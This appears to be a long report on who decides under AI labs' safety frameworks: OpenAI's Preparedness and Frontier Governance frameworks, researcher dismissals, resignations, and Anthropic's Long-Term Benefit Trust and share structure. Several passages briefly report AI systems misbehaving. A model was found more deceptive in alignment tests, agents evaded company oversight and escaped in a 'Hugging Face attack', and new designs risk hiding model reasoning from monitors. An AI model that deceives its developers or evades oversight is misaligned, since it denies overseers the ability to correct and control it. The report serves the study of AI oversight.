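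On September 28, 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal tests. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, Jain said the model had done badly on alignment tests and was more deceptive. So safety tests could still contribute to stopping a release after the merger, at least two months after a public disaster.

### The three dismissals

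On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Their letter to the company's oversight bodies is described earlier in this report. The dispute began over monitoring. Current models write out much of their reasoning as they work, and researchers read it to catch bad behaviour. Some new designs could make models more capable but hide more of that reasoning. Balesni and others drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and he says he discussed it with a director and a senior executive.

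He also says OpenAI had authorised him to talk about it with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and that he removed company secrets first. In September a news site described what it said was a new design in OpenAI's latest model. OpenAI's investigators suspected Greenblatt of being the source. They asked to see the researchers' personal phones and found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. Greenblatt denies leaking anything, and the three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside.

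OpenAI's research leaders said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They denied that the company had ever fired anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. A spokeswoman told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings. Wang says she was told she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email, which she had been given access to for recruiting. The spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. All three say they never got a written explanation of what information they were accused of mishandling.

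An AI developer has good reason to guard its designs. Anthropic has offered METR's staff access much like that of its own employees, but it tells employees not to share model architectures with METR. OpenAI's statements, however, don't show whether it enforced a clear rule or one it had previously let people ignore, as Gebru's colleagues said Google had done. The three went to the safety oversight bodies only after losing their jobs. A charter could have named someone outside research management to hear both sides in confidence before the dismissals took effect.

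OpenAI had dealt with a similar case in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, over an alleged leak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports his claim that he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He has also said the company had earlier given him a formal warning for sending directors a memo about poor security. OpenAI said raising concerns with the board did not lead to his dismissal.

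Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or to raise safety concerns. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported that Wang warned those who remained, in a post on X, that they "could be next, without being told why". Both researchers have an interest in saying so, and OpenAI denies that it punishes dissent. An anonymous survey of employees by an outsider could settle the point better than either side's account, if OpenAI allowed one. The assessors who have since begun work inside OpenAI are not well placed to run it. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

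### Public warnings in 2026

Some people who leave AI companies give reasons too vague for outsiders to use. When Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, he wrote that "the world is in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed out that he didn't say what decision he had in mind. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI the same week, was more specific, and readers can check in a year or two whether she was right. According to Tech Brew (2026), she objected to advertisements in ChatGPT and feared that OpenAI would break its promise to keep them from influencing the chatbot's answers.

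Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September had more effect. He warned that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance that their products would wipe out humanity, and prominent colleagues who were staying at Anthropic publicly endorsed his view of the risk, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Within days the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for the industry to pace its progress. His resignation was not the only cause, because staff had been organising for months. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on the subject. Dismissing several hundred employees would hurt a company far more than replacing one researcher, as the events of November 2023 had shown.

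David Robinson's criticism was harder for OpenAI to dismiss because he had led the writing of its published safety reports for 12 major launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, the company's safety framework. He resigned after three and a half years, at about the time of the three dismissals, and explained why in an Atlantic essay headlined "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

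OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and strengthens the safeguards, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Robinson argued that this "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable, and that the failures grow more dangerous as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He wrote that they should hire safety experts from such industries, and that before they build much more capable models, they need new science to show that models behave well when nobody is watching.

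An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. OpenAI also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. The company had paused some training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But the pauses followed incidents in which its agents had got out of control, so they fit Robinson's description of trial and error at least as well as they fit OpenAI's defence. The cancelled release is better evidence for the company, because OpenAI stopped that model before the public could use it.

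Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’* quotes Robinson as saying that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws". His view is credible because he had helped write OpenAI's rules and watched what happened under them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, also blames the company's culture for the Hugging Face attack and alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

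Yet nuclear plants and airports rely on licences and written procedures as well as culture, and the people who run them can't change the rules to meet a launch date. Robinson himself thought that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies.

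## Who decides under the labs' safety frameworks, 2023–2026

The leading AI developers have written procedures too, although their leaders can usually change them. Since 2023 these developers have published safety frameworks, which specify the safeguards required for different model capabilities. The clauses on who applies the rules take up only a page or two, often in an appendix. They determine whether a safety team's finding can delay a launch or only inform the chief executive's decision.

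### OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its first framework on December 18, 2023, four weeks after it agreed to take Altman back. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) divided the work among four parties. A Preparedness team tested models, watched for misuse and forecast when a model might become dangerous. A Safety Advisory Group (SAG) of staff from across the company weighed the team's evidence and recommended what to do. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee, made the decision. The board could reverse that decision or order a different course.

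The directors would no longer depend on the chief executive for news of safety reviews. The Preparedness team was to send a monthly report to the SAG, leadership and the board, and the board would also receive any case the SAG's chair passed to leadership. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Grants Board Veto Power*, promised to send reports to leadership and the board "concurrently". OpenAI also promised to give the directors documents without their having to ask.

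The board's new power was weaker than the "veto" in that article's headline. OpenAI could release a model unless the directors stepped in, and it set no waiting period between sending them a case and acting on it. A model might have gone on sale before they had time to review it.

The SAG's position was even weaker. Leadership appointed its members and chair in consultation with the board, and membership rotated every year. The chair made the group's final decisions, so one appointee of the chief executive could settle its recommendations. OpenAI asked the SAG to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" without compromising safety, and to treat a pause as a last resort. Leadership could also decide without the SAG, which could not "filibuster".

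OpenAI illustrated the process with two invented cases, neither of which involves a disagreement. In one, a new model turns out to be highly persuasive. In the other, staff forecast that a model will reach the "critical" level in cybersecurity within six months, and development stops until there are enough safeguards. In both cases, the SAG accepts the evidence, the chief executive agrees and the board does not overrule them.

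### The revision of April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept the same order of authority. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommends, leadership makes "all final decisions", and the board may reverse them. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. But OpenAI removed its commitments to produce a monthly report, copy the board on each case, give it documents without being asked, and consult it about appointments to the SAG. OpenAI may still do all of this, but directors who don't know about a disagreement are unlikely to ask for the documents on it.

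OpenAI loosened the outside checks as well. In 2023 it had promised independent third parties would audit its evaluations, at intervals set by the SAG or whenever leadership or the board asked. Under the 2025 text, it works with third parties if it judges that a launch warrants deeper testing and if that testing is available and feasible. OpenAI also gave less priority to the planned yearly drills for rehearsing an emergency, saying it was turning to continuous testing instead.

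The SAG did gain some defined tasks. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and makes the final decision on whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework. Employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. OpenAI refers employees with concerns about a breach to its general policy on raising concerns and promises to investigate.

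Under the 2025 framework, staff in the earlier launch example would send the conflicting results of their biological weapons tests to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The SAG could decide, based on a "holistic judgment" of the evidence, that the model had crossed the threshold, or it could recommend a closer study. It would probably want the ten extra days. But the chief executive could accept the remaining risk on Thursday or act without waiting for the SAG. The model would then launch on Monday unless the directors found out and intervened.

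The framework also has a fast track for risks of severe harm that develop quickly. The SAG processes the report urgently, and its chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership. In 2023 the Preparedness team could request the fast track, but the 2025 text doesn't name a team that can. The fast track speeds up the SAG's advice, but it doesn't automatically stop work on the model or require anyone to tell the board.

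A new clause allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a highly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's and share information to support that claim.

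One reasonable argument for the clause is that strict safeguards on OpenAI's model may prevent little harm if anyone can already get dangerous help from another company's model. But OpenAI would decide whether the conditions had been met, which would mean judging its own commercial rivals. It could also easily keep stronger safeguards than a competitor that had almost none. The condition about overall risk is a more serious restraint, but no outsider has to agree that OpenAI has met it.

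### The framework under strain in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the level below Critical. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment, in which a model causes harm on its own initiative, before large-scale internal deployment at that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California law by omitting these safeguards. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it needed the safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods.

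Both readings have some basis in the text. The requirement has no such condition, but the risk description next to it discusses cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI interpreted its own rule in its own favour, and the state would have had to sue to establish a different reading.

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI denied this and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams each look after one kind of risk. The 2023 framework had required a dedicated team, but the 2025 version did not mention one, so OpenAI could divide the work without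 amending the framework.

The larger problem was Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing to release. In 2025 OpenAI had written that if a model reached the Critical level, it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. It had not specified any, because it expected to update the framework before a model got that far. On August 18, 2026, with Astra possibly at that level already, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company also made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires about 20% more computing. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated its capabilities.

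OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28 and confirmed four days later, in *Path to Astra*, that Astra had reached the Critical level. It still had not published a revised framework. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns for nonprofit control of OpenAI, argues that the company was improvising its safeguards when it needed them. OpenAI can answer that it specified safeguards for Astra, and that it had only said it expected to update the framework first. Whether it broke its own rule depends on whether a blog post counts as specifying safeguards. An amendment to the framework would have gone to the SAG for a recommendation and to leadership for a decision that the board could reverse, but the framework has no such procedure for blog posts.

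OpenAI has since announced stricter rules in more posts. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review required each time a model moves from research to internal deployment and from there to release. These reviews would cover stages at which the Hugging Face agents and others had caused trouble. But OpenAI wrote only that the reviews' conclusions "may be reviewed" with the SAG, whereas the 2025 framework requires test results for every covered model to go to the SAG before deployment. The "may" could be loose drafting, but it leaves unclear whether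 the SAG must see the conclusions.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, gives one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a share in the decision. The officer is in charge of making sure the company designs the policy well and follows it. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the post in October 2024.

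Under version 2 of the policy, which took effect that month, staff reported on what a model could do and how well its safeguards worked. The chief executive and the officer then decided together whether the model had crossed a threshold and whether to release it. Before acting on their decision, they had to send it and the evidence to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors. OpenAI's directors had been entitled to much the same information in 2023.

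The officer therefore had something close to a right of approval, whereas the SAG can only recommend. But the policy had no procedure for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. As a co-founder, Kaplan is harder to push aside than an ordinary employee, but he also owns part of the company and helps direct its research. NASA's technical authorities, by contrast, are not responsible for the schedules of the projects they judge.

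Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches to the officer anonymously. In its policy, Anthropic promises them protection from retaliation and a way to reach a director if the complaint is about the officer. After the row over OpenAI's exit agreements, it also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. In October 2024 it disclosed several small failures to follow the first version of the policy, including a set of tests finished three days late. These lapses were harmless and Anthropic chose to publish them, so they are weak evidence of how the system would handle a serious one.

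Anthropic's policy is harder to amend than OpenAI's. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board has to approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic also promised to publish each new version before it took effect.

The rules could still change shortly before a launch. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models, so that it no longer had to protect them against sophisticated insiders. About a week later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model held to that standard. Defending against a skilled employee with legitimate access is very hard, and the earlier standard may have been more than any company could meet. But an outsider couldn't tell whether Anthropic had corrected a mistake or relaxed a rule it was about to break.

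Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, went much further. Anthropic had promised to pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place, but under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Kaplan told Time magazine that stopping alone would help nobody while others raced ahead. The old promise also had an exception. A footnote in version 2 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a reckless competitor had made Anthropic's own contribution to the danger small, provided Anthropic said so and pressed the American government to act.

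Version 3.0 made that exception, previously in a footnote, central to the policy. Anthropic's leaders would now judge whether the company was far enough ahead for a pause to make sense, and in a close race the answer will usually be no. In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised regular Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, and it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept the officer's post, but an officer who wanted to stop a training run could no longer cite a rule that required stopping regardless of what competitors were doing.

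### Meta's framework

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 gives safety staff a smaller role than OpenAI's or Anthropic's framework does. Research and product teams review the remaining risk, with reviewers from other fields "as needed". A leadership team can then ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. The framework has no equivalent of OpenAI's SAG or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, and it does not involve the board. Google also relies on internal councils.

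Meta committed to stop developing any model that reaches its highest risk level, and to restrict any model at the next level to a small research group. But managers decide which level applies, and nobody outside management has a stated right to see their reasoning. The table compares the main texts, including Anthropic's policy before its 2026 rewrite.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, version 2 | Meta, 2025 |
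|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Preparedness team, then the SAG | Staff evaluators, then the SAG | Staff, with internal and some outside feedback | Research and product teams, other reviewers as needed |
| Who decides | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A leadership team |
| Who can reverse | Board | Board | Nobody named, though the board keeps its general powers | Nobody named |
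| Who receives the findings | Leadership and board at once | Leadership; the SSC can demand reports | Board and Trust, before release | Leadership team |
| Who amends | Leadership, advised by the SAG; board may reverse | Leadership, advised by the SAG; board may reverse | Board, after consulting the Trust | Meta, with no named approver |
| Internal deployment | Training runs covered, no separate rule for internal use | Major new agents covered, and development at the Critical level | Partly, mainly through security rules | Access limits at the two highest risk levels |

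### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on May 28, 2026, to meet its legal duties. It is OpenAI's official framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), and it summarises OpenAI's compliance with the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI risks penalties in California if it doesn't follow this document, according to Not For Private Gain. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond the law.

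The Not For Private Gain coalition calls the new document a watered-down version of the old one and lists four duties that the new one omits. The two texts mostly support the complaint, though the coalition overstates how firm some of the original duties were.

The clearest omission is the halt at the Critical level. The new document describes its top tier for cyberattacks in nearly the same words as the old Critical threshold, but does not require development to stop there. It bars deployment when the remaining risk is unacceptable and allows continued development and internal use when the risk is acceptable, which implies some limit on development but does not state one. The original halt would have lasted only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards.

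OpenAI also changed its promise to work with outside evaluators. The older document says OpenAI "will" work with third parties, but only for launches that OpenAI thinks deserve it. The new one says OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from experts. Because the older promise already depended on OpenAI's judgment, the practical difference is smaller than the change from "will" to "may" suggests.

The SAG's duties have also shrunk. Under the Preparedness Framework, it approves threat models and assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, it makes recommendations that inform OpenAI's justification for accepting a risk, and it can propose amendments. For "additional detail" on governance, OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework's appendix on the SAG's role. A court might have to decide whether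 that reference makes the appendix binding.

The fourth omission concerns models that OpenAI uses only internally. The legal document covers them "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. The Preparedness Framework covers any internal agent that is a substantial advance on earlier systems, and requires protection during development for models at the Critical level. The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test. OpenAI's agents had got around the company's oversight, but it is unclear whether a test counts as a deployment.

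In other respects the legal document is stricter. It covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It includes manipulation, a risk close to the persuasion category that OpenAI dropped from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, and it has no clause on adjusting safeguards because of a competitor. But it is weaker on who must do what about these harms, which matters more than breadth to a safety team that wants to stop something.

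OpenAI's voluntary framework may also create legal risk for the company. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to order changes and take away profits from the practices it objects to, the Associated Press reported. If a court accepts the deception argument, a company could be liable for a public promise even when no AI law required it to make one. Companies would then have a reason both to keep their promises and to make fewer of them.

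### Rewriting the rules

An executive who can amend a framework can remove a rule that blocks a launch. At OpenAI, the SAG advises and leadership decides on both launches and amendments, so the same person can approve a model and the change that makes it acceptable. The board can reverse either decision if it learns of it in time. Anthropic requires its board to approve amendments, which is a better safeguard on paper, but Anthropic still dropped the pause commitment from its policy. Requiring board approval means that more people must agree to weaken a rule and answer for it afterwards, but it doesn't always prevent the change.

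Developers respond that nobody knows enough yet to write permanent rules. OpenAI admitted in 2023 that its thresholds were "speculative" and said it would refine them. Under its first framework, it measured the risk that remained after safeguards by retesting a model's capabilities with the safeguards in place. It later called this approach "flawed" and decided to examine each safeguard separately. If OpenAI had been unable to change the 2023 text, it would have had to keep using a method it no longer trusted. OpenAI also argued in 2025 that it needed tests that could keep up with its more frequent releases, and that more capable models would require it to plan safeguards as well as measure risks.

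Leaving rules unchanged can also do harm. The coalition Not For Private Gain complains that by September 2026 OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework for 17 months, despite promising to review it at least once a year. The framework still described the company as it was before the 2025 restructuring, left out the SSC's new power to require safeguards or stop a release, and had nothing specific for a model at the Critical level. The coalition objects that OpenAI rewrote its rules after an accident, when it was supposed to do so before one.

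But the case for learning from experience applies mostly to tests, thresholds and safeguards, and doesn't explain why the board should stop receiving monthly reports. Nothing OpenAI learned about cybersecurity or biology between 2023 and 2025 made it less useful for directors to see a warning at the same time as the chief executive. In the change log for the 2025 revision, OpenAI describes the governance changes as a clarification and doesn't mention that it dropped those reports.

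A framework could have different amendment rules for its technical and governance clauses. Safety staff could update a test when they find a better one, while only the board could change who decides and who must be informed. Executives could tighten a safeguard immediately but could weaken one only after the public had seen the change. Anthropic's promise to publish changes before they take effect partly meets this condition. OpenAI's legal framework gives the company up to 30 days after a material change to publish it with reasons, so it could change a rule and launch a model under the new version before explaining either. A waiting period would sometimes delay a harmless model because of a badly written rule, but a company could avoid most of those delays by revising its rules when it has no launch coming up.

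## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, 2023–2026

Anthropic's board has to approve any change to the company's safety policy, so the power to pick directors brings influence over that policy. Since 2023 that power has moved in stages to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body designed to have five trustees and no financial stake in the company. Anthropic kept the trust when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, but it also gave its seven co-founders new powers that leave the trust with less control of the board than its official majority suggests.

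### A share that elects directors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its directors may therefore put safety ahead of profit, but shareholders could still elect directors who don't want to. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) presents the trust as Anthropic's main addition to the standard legal form.

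In May 2023, at the close of a funding round, Anthropic amended its certificate of incorporation to create a new kind of share, Class T, for the trust alone. The share lets the trust elect and remove a certain number of directors, but it has no claim on profits and generally carries no vote on matters that other shareholders vote on. Because the trust's right over directors is in the certificate, Anthropic's executives can't withdraw it by rewriting a policy, as OpenAI's leaders can with the duties of the SAG.

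The number of directors the trust could elect was to rise in stages as time passed and Anthropic raised more money. Under the version of the certificate quoted in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the last stage, in which the trust could elect a majority, would begin on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first.

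Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health. Anthropic has also announced the appointments of Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar and former judge, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Anthropic describes the trust's job as selecting directors and advising the board and the company's leaders.

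The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. None of these four became known for AI safety research. They may still be good at choosing directors, but a trustee who wants to know whether executives are interpreting a test result too favorably will need technical help, and the obvious people to ask work for those executives.

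Two rules have entitled the trustees to information about company decisions, but neither lets them block those decisions. Anthropic must notify them of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Version 2 of its safety policy also entitled them to see launch decisions in advance.

### Seven seats on the board

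The trust elected its first director, Jay Kreps of the data company Confluent, in May 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed a year later. The trust's other directors are Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. When Narasimhan joined on April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board.

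By October the trust had lost its majority. Kreps had left the board and one of the trust's four seats was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Common shareholders had elected two of the other three directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares had elected the third, Yasmin Razavi. As long as the seat stayed empty, the trust's three directors could not outvote these three, and loops notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would break a tie.

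The public offering changed the arrangement again. The trust elects three directors, and other shareholders elect three. The founders hold just over half of the votes for the shareholders' three seats. The trust nominates the seventh director, who could break ties, but the board's nominating committee must consent before that director can join or be removed. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* adds that the founders will probably control the committee.

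Nasdaq's rules normally require independent directors on that committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust has so much power over its board. Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a founder, on the committee, where she can help reject the trust's candidate.

In the earlier launch example, suppose Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer want to release the model on Monday, and all the trustees think this is reckless. The trustees can't veto the release, because it doesn't need the trust's approval. They can raise the matter with the directors they elected, who don't have to obey them but may agree and ask for a board vote.

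Stopping the launch takes four votes. If the trust's three directors vote to stop it and the other shareholders' three vote to go ahead, the seventh director decides. If that director sides with the founders, the trustees could replace all three of their own directors and still lose four to three. If the seventh director sides with the trust, the board can postpone the launch and could even dismiss the chief executive. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, the trust can't dismiss him itself under the powers in the prospectus.

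The board once planned for DeepMind would have had three independent directors with the deciding votes. Anthropic has one such seat, and both the trust and the committee must accept the candidate for it. This could produce a fair-minded director, but it could also leave the seat empty for months if the two can't agree.

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that Class T has no vote on general shareholder matters beyond the election and removal of its directors. The trust can also block a few specific decisions, such as the conversion of its own share into an ordinary one, which requires its consent, according to loops. Some reports describe broader power. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, without limiting this to a few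 matters.

### The founders' share and the override

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock, and its largest investors do not hold the most votes.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, one of them subject to the nominating committee's consent | None |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a jointly owned company | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
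| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain special matters only | None |
| A | Public shareholders and others | One per share, 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The founders vote among themselves on how to use their Class F share, with one vote each, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore needs the support of three of the other six. This is an internal limit on his power. Jared Kaplan, who became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, is also one of the seven founders.

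The founders' share will expire once most of them are no longer involved. The board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point, but expects the most dangerous period of AI development to be over by then, at least by Anthropic's own forecasts.

Before the offering, the trust's critics worried more about a stockholder override than about the founders' votes. Anthropic had said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It called these provisions failsafes and said they were needed because the trust was an experiment. It also said the required majority would rise as the trust gained power, but did not give the percentages.

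*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early and influential criticism, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. According to the post, the trust exists to act against people with enormous sums at stake, and a badly drafted agreement could leave it unable to do so even without deliberate sabotage. The trust agreement was still not public in early October 2026. After finding no override in the certificate, loops concluded that it must be in the agreement.

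The missing percentages determine how easily shareholders could have ended the trust. If 60% of the votes had been enough, a few large investors might have been able to end it over one expensive delay. If 90% had been required, any group with slightly more than a tenth of the votes could have protected it. Outsiders would also need to know whether shares without ordinary voting rights count, since Amazon and Google could then decide the outcome.

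There is a good argument for some kind of override. Trustees who pick their own successors and don't answer to shareholders could become careless, or fall under the influence of a government or a competitor, and somebody has to be able to remove them. Anthropic's structure is better than OpenAI's, according to a paper described by Fortune (2026) in June, even though a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement. But if an override is easy to use, it could also be used against a trust that is doing its job well.

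According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, since the offering the founders can overrule the trust if employees support them. Employees vote through their Class E shares, and each employee's number of votes depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. This gives more say to people who have given up some of their own gains. It also reduces Wall Street's influence over the override, which depends on the people inside Anthropic who build the models.

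Anthropic's employees can vote, whereas OpenAI's had to threaten to leave to get their way in November 2023. The trust would therefore be weakest in a dispute where the founders and most employees agreed and only the trustees wanted to stop.

Anthropic defends the founders' role by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). They left OpenAI together in 2020 and have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. The new structure protects against impatient investors, but it does much less to protect the public from a mistake that the founders make together.

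### Amazon and Google

Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Both hold Class N shares, which have no vote except where the law requires one. If either company sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares will generally convert to Class A shares with ordinary votes, but those votes will still be part of the 49.9% that the founders can outvote.

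Like Microsoft at OpenAI, Amazon and Google have leverage over Anthropic but no votes. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud computing and $110 billion on Amazon's, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. If it needs more chips than it has ordered, or more time to pay, it will have to ask suppliers like these. Both companies also sell their cloud customers access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Alphabet, Google's parent, was among six firms that invested $26 billion in Anthropic alongside the public offering.

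None of this shows that either company has tried to influence a safety decision. As suppliers, they have little reason to object to a pause, since Anthropic has to pay them anyway, but they also own shares and could lose billions if a delayed model lowered the share price.

The contracts also put pressure on Anthropic without anyone threatening it, because a pause would reduce its income but not most of its bills. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

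Anthropic could afford a pause for now. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and received about $79 billion more from the offering, so it could pay the coming year's commitments with almost no revenue. But more than $800 billion in commitments falls due after the first 12 months, and directors who think a long pause is necessary would have to consider whether the company could survive it.

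### The trust's part in the decisions of 2026

The board had to consult the trust before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, so the trustees should have had a chance to object. No objection or endorsement from them is publicly known. The directors they had elected could not have blocked the change by themselves, because those directors did not have a majority until Narasimhan joined in April.

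The trust may have had the right to a majority well before that. A commenter on the certificate thought it probably did, since Anthropic seemed to have raised more than $6 billion by November 2024. The last stage was to begin eight months after the board formally determined that the company had reached that milestone. If the board had done so at the time, the stage would have begun by July 2025, nine months before the trust's appointees reached a majority. Outsiders can't tell whether the trustees were slow to use their power or were waiting for the board's determination. Kingston, a business ethics professor, answered "Kinda" after looking into whether the trust had got its promised majority.

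The delay may have been innocent, since people who understand a company like Anthropic, have time for it and have no conflicting interests are hard to find. Still, Anthropic changed its most important safety promise during the delay, and a trust that had filled its seats would have been in a stronger position to insist on changes.

Anthropic also paused some of its training and testing in the summer of 2026. Its executives could have ordered this without the trust's consent, so we can't infer from the pauses that the trustees asked for them. A trustee might have urged Amodei to stop, or might have learned of the pauses afterwards. Minutes or a short annual report by the trust would show what part the trustees played, but loops notes that the trust has no duty to publish anything about itself.

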